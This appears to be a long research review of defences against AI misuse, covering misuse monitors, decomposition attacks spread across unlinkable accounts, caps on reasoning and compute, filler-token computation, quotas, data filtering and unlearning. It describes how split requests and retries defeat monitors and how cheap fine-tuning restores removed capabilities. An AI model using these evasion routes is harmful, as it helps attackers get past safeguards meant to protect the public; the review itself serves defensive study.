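Brown and colleagues compared the two approaches using AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A standard safety classifier judging one prompt at a time scored 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of both raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

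In one experiment, researchers kept each account's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small judge and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one. When harmful requests were a small share of an adversary's otherwise ordinary traffic, performance fell, and false alarms rose sharply for every detector tested.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) reports higher detection rates. The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, and in some of them the agent carries out a harmful goal in small steps. Most of the paper's monitors caught between 78% and 96% of these harmful transcripts while wrongly flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

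That false-alarm rate is very high for a real service, for the same reason that the bank's topic filter turned away so many genuine customers. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

Pramod and colleagues also measured how often the alarm came at the right time, after the agent's first harmful commitment but before it completed the goal. This happened in 14% to 50% of harmful transcripts, depending on the monitor. Nearly all the other detected cases had early alarms, often during preparation that was harmless in itself. A provider worried mainly about disasters might accept early alarms, but these stop work that could still turn out to be innocent. The monitors also responded to how harmful a request sounded. With most of the underlying models, even monitors told to judge only the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts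 in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step.

One model wrote all the agents' replies in this benchmark, and Pramod and colleagues say their results don't show how well monitors would perform against a deliberate adversary. Another audit, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), suggests they might perform badly. It reports that a sequential monitor caught 12.1% of successful attacks and flagged 15.1% of clean conversations, which is slightly worse than flagging conversations at random.

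### Requests that nobody can connect

All these monitors must identify which requests belong together. A provider can see one account's history if it stores the traffic, as Anthropic does for its strongest models. It may also be able to link accounts by timing, network details or similar wording. It can't see what the same person asks other providers, what an open-weight model does on a private computer, or what people do with the answers. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the openly harmful part went to the weak model, so the strong model's provider would have received only ordinary programming questions. The transcripts in the October benchmark contain the harmful act itself, which makes detection much easier.

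Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, analysed this limit for a single provider. They distinguish a linkable group, the requests that the provider can connect, from an access coalition, the requests whose answers end up with the same party. If three accounts each asked for a different piece of a program, the provider's records would be identical whether the accounts belonged to three students or to one person, so no analysis of those records could tell the two cases apart, however good the model.

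Sun and colleagues prove that a defence can still work if honest users have recognisable accounts and attackers arrive on new ones, because the provider can then treat newcomers more strictly. If honest users also arrive on new accounts, the provider has to treat them and attackers alike. Even when honest users have recognisable accounts, an attacker who can retry enough times will almost always succeed against any defence that rarely blocks honest users.

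As a rough calculation, suppose a task needs four pieces, the average in their test, and the provider blocks a random 1% of requests for such pieces. All four get through on the first try about 96% of the time, or 99.96% if the attacker can repeat each blocked request once.

One test of ten defences used 91 tasks that models refuse and 11,393 honest requests for pieces of those tasks. The defences were allowed to block at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of them stopped the attacks within these limits, including one with exact information about which piece each request would provide. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

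Sun and colleagues chose tasks because each piece looks acceptable by itself, so their results don't show how many harmful tasks can be split this way. For tasks that can, they recommend getting evidence from outside the requests. A provider could verify identities, make new accounts harder to open, or control how people use the answers. Anthropic's checks on security teams verify identities for a small group. Extending these checks to everyone would make the service harder to access and reduce users' privacy.

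### The step that needs the strongest model

Providers of the strongest models can reply that if weak models could do the whole task, the attacker wouldn't need to combine them with a strong one. When combining models helps, it is often because one step is too hard for any model the attacker can run privately. That step has to go through a company that can refuse it, charge for it or ask who wants it. Brown and colleagues' results support this, since their weak models did badly without the strong model's answers.

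Refusing to do the hard step of an attack works best when that step is rare in ordinary work. If thousands of programmers ask for the same thing every day, refusing it does far more harm than it prevents. Refusal also depends on few companies selling a model capable of the step, because otherwise the attacker can go to another provider or divide the requests among several.

The hard step also gets easier to do elsewhere as weak models improve. Brown and colleagues measure what a strong model adds as

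uplift = success with the strong model − success with the weak model alone

A better open-weight model raises the second term, so the strong model's uplift can shrink while the attacker succeeds just as often or more. A falling uplift therefore means that one company's product adds less to the attacker's success, but the risk to the public may not have fallen. For example, weaker models could also find the software flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's test, so an attacker no longer needed the strongest model for that work.

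## Limits on reasoning length, context and computing budget

A provider that can't tell which requests belong to an attack can still limit how much computing each request gets. It can cap the number of tokens in a reply or in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, accept only short inputs, or stop a job once it has cost a certain amount. Unlike a filter, these limits don't depend on what a request is about, so disguising a request doesn't get around them. But they also restrict honest customers whose questions need long answers.

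Whether a cap prevents a task depends on how much computation the task needs, and especially on how many of its steps must be done in sequence.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups in a row hide an apple, a bell, a coin, a die and an egg, in that order. Someone reads out four swaps and asks where the coin is.

| Places swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | coin, bell, apple, die, egg |
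| 3 and 5 | coin, bell, egg, die, apple |
| 2 and 3 | coin, egg, bell, die, apple |
| 1 and 5 | apple, egg, bell, die, coin |

The coin ends up in fifth place. Each row of the table depends on the row above it, and the order of the swaps matters. Doing the second swap before the first would leave the egg, instead of the coin, in first place after two swaps.

Other questions about the same list don't depend on the order of the swaps. A hundred people could count the swaps involving the middle cup if each checked one swap at the same time and raised a hand if it moved that cup. Tracking the cups can also be shared out, but less completely. People could merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This would take four rounds for 16 swaps and ten for 1,000. The number of rounds grows with the list, and nobody knows a practical method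 that takes the same number for a list of any length.

A language model does a fixed number of rounds of computation for each token. In one forward pass, each layer of its network works on the results of the layer below, and the developer fixes the number of layers before training. A longer prompt gives each layer more text to work on but doesn't add layers. If a model has to track cups through a list of swaps that is too long for its layers, it can't finish before it has to produce its next token.

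A model can avoid this limit by writing out its intermediate results. Once it has written "coin, bell, apple, die, egg", the next forward pass starts from that text at the first layer, so all the layers are available for the next swap. A model that writes one row per swap needs only enough layers for a single swap. A cap on written reasoning removes this option.

### Counting the steps in one pass

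In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a way to measure how much step-by-step work a model can do between one readable token and the next. They break a network's arithmetic into operations that take at most two inputs, such as one addition or one multiplication. The depth of the resulting circuit is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers has depth two, because two pairs can be added at the same time and the two totals then added together.

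The depth of a network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function:

depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The circuits must not be vastly larger than the network, because otherwise a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count as very shallow. Opaque serial depth is the largest such depth between two points that a person can read. In an ordinary language model, those points are tokens. Finding the smallest circuit for a real network is probably infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the operations the network performs.

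| Model | Most sequential steps per token |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

These figures assume the longest input each model accepts, but input length barely changes them. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps. But if the same model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the chain of steps can be up to 1,000 times as long, or over 11 million steps.

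The bound comes from the network's design, so it holds whatever the developer trains the model to do. It doesn't show how many of those steps a model uses well, and nobody can convert 11,662 operations into a number of cup swaps. The bound also depends on which points count as readable. Some experimental models feed their internal state back into the network instead of a token, and can go through many passes without writing anything. To limit computation in such a model, a deployer has to count its passes, because counting visible words would miss most of them.

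### A ceiling that training cannot raise

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn limited depth into a limit on accuracy. They call a computation shallow if the number of rounds stays the same however long the input gets. One forward pass is shallow, and so is any fixed number of passes. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow computation can reach on it. For inputs of length n,

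ceiling(d, s) = highest chance of a right answer among circuits with at most d rounds and nˢ gates

A gate here can read any number of inputs at once, so counting a whole list takes very few rounds.

The main theorem concerns a model that reasons in writing. Suppose that, just before the model answers, someone replaces its reasoning with text that doesn't depend on that reasoning, such as a row of dots or a copy of the question. The model's accuracy then can't exceed the task's ceiling, for some d and s that depend on the model. The ceiling is defined as the best accuracy a shallow computation can achieve, and producing the replacement and the answer is a shallow computation because it takes only a fixed number of rounds. The argument doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model.

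The same reasoning applies to an output cap. A service limited to 500 output tokens runs at most 500 forward passes, however long the question is. If a task's accuracy ceiling is below 100%, the service must get some sufficiently long questions wrong.

The accuracy ceiling varies greatly between tasks, and for counting it is 100%. The hardest example from He and colleagues is a variant of the cups task in which each instruction rearranges five objects in one of the 60 ways that an even number of swaps can produce. For long lists of instructions, its ceiling is 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

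That result needs several assumptions:

- The model has a fixed number of layers, and the precision of its numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input.
- Circuits with a fixed number of rounds can't do everything that circuits with a slowly growing number can. This is a standard conjecture in computer science (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), but nobody has proved it, and He and colleagues use a slightly stronger form.
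- The list is long enough. The theorem doesn't give a length at which a particular model must fail.

If the precision of the numbers is also fixed, no conjecture is needed for the different task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

He and colleagues tested the theorem on small models trained from scratch. When the models wrote out their steps, they solved every list of up to 128 instructions. When filler replaced the steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Models that had to answer without writing anything kept track of about the first 8 instructions with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, so doubling the layers roughly quadrupled the number they could track. Models trained to write down only some of the intermediate results did no better than guessing.

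The same task is hard for full-sized open models. The researchers gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters an object with 60 possible orientations and a list of rotations to apply. With full reasoning, the largest model got 62% right for lists of four rotations and 29% for lists of eight. Without reasoning, no model got more than 3%. The low scores without reasoning are weaker evidence for the theorem than they seem, because four rotations is a short list and the models also scored no more than 3% without reasoning on two versions of the task whose ceiling is 100%. They probably failed more because of what they had learned than because of any proved limit.

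### What a short answer leaves intact

A deployer also needs to know how a cap affects answers to ordinary questions. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured this with three open-weight models. Each model first answered directly, with a cap of 32 tokens for most benchmarks, 64 for harder mathematics and 256 for code. It then answered the same questions with step-by-step reasoning and up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-32B, the largest model, and the range of changes across all three.

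| Benchmark | Short cap | With reasoning | Change in points, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 39.9% | 93.8% | +54 to +68 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 31.9% | 87.3% | +55 to +68 |
| Knowledge in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 82.0% | 84.4% | +2 to +5 |
| School science (ARC) | 94.5% | 95.2% | 0 to +3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 62.2% | 85.4% | −29 to +23 |

Under the short cap, the models kept nearly all their accuracy on knowledge and science questions but lost most of it on mathematics. The loss grew with the number of steps a problem needed. On the school word problems, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 54.2% of one-step problems under the cap but only 7.1% of the 14 problems with seven or more steps. With reasoning, it solved more than 90% of both kinds. Changing the names and numbers in the problems left the gap between the two conditions about as large, so the models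 weren't simply remembering answers from their training data.

On the programming tasks, reasoning raised the largest model's score by 23 points but lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's from 74.4% to 45.7%. Kurtulush reports the drop as unexplained. A cap of 256 tokens leaves enough room to write a short function, so this part of the experiment mostly compared writing code immediately with explaining it first.

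The experiment has other weaknesses. The instructions changed along with the cap, so it can't separate their effects. A reply of 32 tokens also takes 32 forward passes, not one. The models may have seen the knowledge questions in training, and they scored so high on the science questions that reasoning had little room to help. Unlike many current models, none of the three was built to reason at length before answering.

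He et al. tested what happens when a reasoning model runs out of tokens by cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning on problems from a difficult mathematics competition and making it answer at once. It got 13% right with the first quarter of its reasoning, 33% with half, and 60% with three quarters. These figures are close to how often the answer had already appeared in the part they kept (16%, 38% and 68%). A cap that interrupts a model's reasoning therefore tends to produce a wrong answer, and a deployer who doesn't tell the customer about the cutoff may make the service less reliable without making it any safer.

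A low token limit is a poor defence against a model revealing a single dangerous fact, because a model that knows the fact can state it in 32 tokens. The limit works much better against tasks such as planning a long attack, where each step depends on the last.

### Computing on meaningless tokens

Models can do some extra computation on text that carries no information. Researchers insert filler tokens, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it can't contain any reasoning, but the model's layers process it, and the answer can use the results.

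*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested whether filler improved the accuracy of 13 recent models that weren't allowed to reason in writing. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on multiplying four-digit numbers from 71.8% to 81.8%, and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations from 45.8% to 57.0%. Some other models gained nothing, and a few did slightly worse. The best filler depended on the model and the task, and the gains were small compared with those from written reasoning. Filler also helped Opus 4.5 to check a hidden condition, whether its answer was odd, while it did the multiplication. It caught 44.5% of the odd answers with filler and 33.5% without.

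The gains can be larger on some tasks. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler raised the accuracy of the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 on short chains of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%. When the model had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, accuracy rose only from 21.1% to 24.1%. Accuracy increased with longer filler up to a point, then levelled off and later declined.

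Brauer and colleagues also examined the model's internal state. With written reasoning, each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it down. With filler, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. This fits He and colleagues' view that filler adds width and not depth, so it should help with parallel work. For example, filler might let a model look up two facts separately, but it shouldn't let the model track an ever longer list of swaps.

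When the customer or the deployer supplies the filler, it counts as input, so an output cap doesn't limit it. A deployer who wants to limit computation therefore has to limit the input as well.

The findings on filler are part of a wider disagreement about how much of a model's reasoning takes place in the text it writes. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should treat the model's hidden states as the main place where reasoning happens and the written text as a partial view of it. Wang accepts that extra sequential computation explains part of the gain from reasoning, and that written steps matter more in tasks that force a model to depend on them. Even if the text is a poor account of how the model reached its answer, a token cap still limits how many forward passes the model gets, because each written token requires another one.

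### Long inputs and lost counts

A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once, and a deployer can set a lower limit. A bank might accept only 2,000 tokens per conversation because customers don't need to paste in long texts to ask about a card. This saves money and stops customers from using the assistant to work through a long document in a single conversation.

The size of a model's context window is a poor guide to how well the model uses it. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models rows of identical items and asked how many items each row contained. Each model counted almost perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items, about 0.045% of the median model's context window, and the best model reached 627. Changing the item or the punctuation between items could change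 a model's limit severalfold.

Written reasoning didn't raise the median in 77 comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off, although it used a median of 224 times as many output tokens. Dai and Fan attribute this to the difficulty of keeping notes on identical items. A model that writes "25 so far" has no way to mark where it stopped, because the 25th item looks like the 26th. Cup swaps are easier to follow because a model can write the order of the cups beside the number of the swap. Similarly, on tasks with a running value they could name, three models handled loads up to several times their counting limits.

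Dai and Fan hypothesize that some long projects resemble counting, because every earlier result matters and no single note records them all. The counting limit is easy to avoid with help from outside the model. A customer can split a list of 1,000 items into 25 pieces of 40, have the model count each piece, and add up the answers. A coding agent can count the items with one command.

### Limits that a better model could break

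Switching to a stronger model would affect the limits on depth and the limits on counting differently. The Gemma 3 bounds and the ceiling theorem hold for any weights in a network of the given design, so better training can't break them, but a developer can raise the limits by building a network with more layers.

Proved limits are often too loose to matter in practice. In 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu proved that a transformer of a given size must fail at a certain chain of dependent steps once the prompt exceeds a certain length. Their theorem motivated Kurtulush's experiment, but Kurtulush calculated that for Qwen-2.5-7B this length is a number of tokens with more than 10³⁴ digits. The model's poor results on school mathematics therefore don't follow from the theorem, even if a shortage of depth also explains them.

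Observed limits are much closer to what customers will run into, but they can change with the next release. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, GPT-5.2 multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 33.2% of the time without written reasoning, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.5% of the time. The researchers had less control over how these two models answered than over most of the others, but the gap is very large. A deployer relying on a reasoning cap to prevent such arithmetic would have lost that protection by upgrading. Counting has improved more slowly, with the median limit rising only 1.6-fold across the release years that Dai and Fan studied, while context windows grew about 80-fold. But Dai and Fan know of no theorem that rules out models counting further, so a new training method could remove this limit too.

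### What $300 buys

A spending limit covers everything a model does on a job, including reasoning, tool calls and failed attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured what some of the strongest models can do under such a limit. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. To solve a problem, a model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof.

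According to Epoch AI (2026), each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four AI systems tested solved none. It reportedly disproved one conjecture for $218 in 15 hours and proved another for $247 in 16 hours. With a $200 limit, it would have solved neither if the runs had gone the same way.

Epoch also made further attempts outside the official run. Over all of them, Astra reportedly solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with two problems for about $20,000 in the official run. Most of the other problems remained unsolved after two to five attempts.

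The official score could understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a result in Lean is an extra burden, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* points out. Two successes are also too few for a precise estimate. By late October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, so one model's results under a $300 limit were far below what was possible. A deployer's spending limit makes each attempt less likely to succeed and makes a determined customer pay more, but a test at one budget can't show what a larger budget would achieve.

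### One call or many

Most of these limits apply to a single call, meaning one request and its reply. Suppose a service allows only enough reasoning for the model to track eight swaps per call. A customer with a list of 1,000 swaps can ask about the first eight, save the resulting order of the cups, and start the next call from there, reaching the answer after 125 calls.

The saved result is one of the 120 possible orders of five objects. Recording it takes about seven bits, so it would fit within a very strict output cap or in seven yes/no replies.

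Mistakes accumulate. If each call is right 99% of the time, all 125 are right only about 28% of the time. The customer could make each call three times and accept the answer that comes up at least twice. If the errors are independent, this raises the chance that all 125 answers are right to about 96%, at three times the cost.

Splitting a long task across several calls works only if the customer can write down what the next call needs. ARC Prize reports that on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, the standard software let Astra carry forward notes it had chosen to keep. The notes were enough for most of the score, but Astra did much better with software that preserved its internal reasoning between calls. A provider could make long projects harder by not preserving a model's reasoning between calls, but customers would still have their notes.

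Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach a related conclusion about models with a memory that people can't read. If a model can store its internal state and later build on it, the size of the network no longer limits how long its unseen reasoning can become. They say that counting the total number of calls could give a limit, but that it would probably be too high to be reassuring.

An account-wide quota limits the total tokens, calls or money that one account can use in a day or a month, however the customer divides the work. The customer with the cups would need a quota large enough for 125 calls, or 375 with the repeats. Quotas matter most for work that improves with more computing, such as the hacking tasks on which the newest models do better with extra tokens. They don't prevent a short harmful answer, which uses very little of the quota.

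A quota works only as well as the provider can tell who holds each account. Suppose a service allowed each account $300 of computing a month, enough for one attempt at a problem. In Epoch's official run, Astra solved one problem for every 34 it tried, so a customer with one account and similar results would wait almost three years for a solution. Someone with 34 accounts could expect one in a month. Customers can also spread their work over several companies. Tighter quotas hinder more of these people but also hinder honest heavy users, so a provider may prefer to raise the allowance for customers whose identity it has checked.

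A quota that resets every month limits how fast a customer can work, but not how much they can eventually do. It can stop an attacker who has to finish before the victim fixes a software flaw, but it makes little difference to someone who can save their results and continue the next month.

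## Models with a capability removed in training

Quotas, schemas, allowlists, filters and identity checks leave the model's abilities in place. A developer can instead try to produce a model that lacks a particular ability, so that someone who gets past every check or steals the weights finds little of that ability to use.

Developers have two main methods for removing a capability. Data filtering removes text about a subject from the training data before training begins. Unlearning trains a finished model further so that its outputs no longer show what it learned about the subject. Unlearning is much cheaper because it doesn't require training a new model from scratch, but it has proved easier to undo.

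### A model that never read the biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The team came mainly from the non-profit lab EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. All the models had the same design and were trained on 550 billion tokens, but the team filtered the text for some of them to keep out knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. As a safe substitute for that knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology.

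The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier could then judge the rest, to avoid removing harmless documents such as a news story that mentioned pathogens twice. The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of a final batch richer in science and instructions. A weaker version used the classifier only on the final batch and removed 5.0% of it. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

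The effect was hard to measure because a model can often guess the answers in WMDP-Bio. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone. In a second test, with 1,076 questions, they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it assigned to each answer.

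On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than one treated with Circuit Breakers, the method that Yunis and colleagues used to keep a model on its subject. The team that trained the filtered models found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. However, they had trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and all of their models were weaker than other open models of the same size.

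The filter's main advantage was that it made the removed knowledge harder to restore. The researchers fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the Circuit Breakers models. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which a company might do for legitimate reasons, quickly weakened Circuit Breakers but had no effect on the filtered models.

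The filter did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they could still read and use facts they had not learned. Models with both the filter and Circuit Breakers failed even when given the abstract, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

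A model trained on filtered data could therefore use a search tool to find much of what was left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the search tool directly, so the model adds little. This argument is weaker if the model is better than its user at combining what it finds.

The team also added false documents about biology to the training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. The documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

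### How much a filter removes

Anthropic published a smaller result in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the lead over random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge didn't drop significantly. The unfiltered model was only a little better than guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove, and the experiment can't show how the method would work on a model with extensive knowledge of these weapons.

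The experiment also showed that it is hard to judge a filter in advance. A classifier built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best at sorting test documents written by a language model. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on the documents flagged by the first classifier, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

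If a cookery article about peanuts includes two sentences on treating a severe allergic reaction, a filter that removes medical text by discarding whole documents must either discard the recipes too or keep the medical sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid only the medical tokens, replacing each with a placeholder that the model didn't learn to predict. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because small models can learn enough of it to measure.

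Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions after filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and did not affect their scores in other subjects. The researchers also estimated that an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the full amount of computing to predict medical text as badly as the token-filtered model, and about one thirtieth to predict it as badly as the document-filtered model.

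Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers of the strongest ones. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of their own size, but they still knew more about the removed subject than the smaller filtered models did. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

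Commercial developers also filter training data, but reveal little about it. OpenAI said it filtered the training data of its open-weight model for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies often don't report how much data they removed, which makes their filters hard to compare.

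### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not many, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the main obstacle. Making the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume that training on 305 million tokens is enough to restore what the *Deep Ignorance* filter removed. They estimate that the computing for a single run would cost about $50 if the attacker already had the data.

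They also ran their own test on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids and whose developers typically release the weights. They removed all viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and almost no worse at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the removed families restored nearly all of the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing, but even at 3 billion parameters the fine-tuning cost only $47 to $79. An attacker could find this data more easily than weapons research, because databases of viral proteins are public.

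A developer can slow recovery by making the model worse at the unwanted subject throughout training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

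| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At the larger size, suppression during training multiplied the number of tokens needed to recover the capability by 20, to 2.09 million. That is still only about one ten-thousandth of the tokens the model was trained on. Suppression reduced general ability only slightly, but it reduced ability in biology, the closest subject, more. In a longer attack, the suppressed model also lost its advantage over the token-filtered one on medical questions. All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and nobody has published such a comparison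 at the scale of a Claude or GPT model.

### Removed or only hidden

Most unlearning methods pursue two goals at once. The simplest, gradient difference, trains the model to minimise

loss = −L(forget) + α × L(retain)

where L(forget) is the model's prediction error on the subject it should lose, L(retain) is its error on other text, and α sets how much the second matters. The minus sign means that training raises the error on the unwanted subject. Another common method, RMU, pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a random direction and tries to keep the others unchanged.

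A model that answers badly after a capability is removed in training may have lost the knowledge or merely stopped using it. Researchers can test this by briefly retraining the model on the removed subject and measuring how quickly it recovers. A quick recovery suggests that the model kept the knowledge, but it might also be new learning from the retraining.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes information or only makes it harder to access. In one test, they made Llama 3 8B unlearn the years of a set of 20th-century events, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on the remaining 157. The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated one, so if the retrained model gets the 157 right, it must still have had that information after unlearning.

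Their definition of removal is strict. Write θ for the weights before unlearning, U(θ) for the weights afterwards, and Y for the true answer to a question. The method has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the model had learned that date, a method that truly removed the fact would leave weights that don't differ in any predictable way. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from a recovery rate:

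recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's score on the held-out facts divided by the original model's, so scores of 66% and 75% would give a rate of 88%. In the experiments, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods on everything the model had learned in its original training. A check used the birth years of invented people, which the model had never seen. Retraining it on other people's birth years raised its score to no higher than 31%, so the retraining doesn't itself teach the answers.

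The test is better at showing that a method hid knowledge than at showing that the method removed it. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, and retraining on some facts might then fail to uncover the others. The test also works only for separate facts. Deeb and Roger point out that a skill such as programming is hard to divide into pieces that reveal nothing about each other.

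Other studies also found that most unlearning hides knowledge instead of removing it. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), five common methods reduced a model's accuracy on chosen facts to 0%. After retraining on a tenth of those facts, accuracy on the rest rose above 60% in the worst case. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports accuracy below 40% after unlearning, compared with 35% for guessing. For most methods, accuracy passed 45% after one round of retraining and reached about 50% after five.

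*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how fine-tuning a model on harmless text can bring forgotten content back, so an attacker doesn't always need the forgotten material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that alters only a model's activations, not its weights. The attack raised the score on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, slightly above the 64.4% the model scored before unlearning.

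Newer methods resist retraining better in their designers' tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares a standard unlearning method with a hardened version. Retraining on 60 samples brought accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 63% with the standard method and 36% with the hardened one. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports less recovery of the removed capability across several datasets, with no comparable loss of general ability.

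Such results depend on how hard the testers tried. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports tests of several well-known unlearning methods, some of which their inventors had presented as robust. None of them prevented the model from relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates (the size of each training step). Deeb and Roger got the same result with a method that others had designed to resist fine-tuning. An attack with sixty samples is also small compared with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used.

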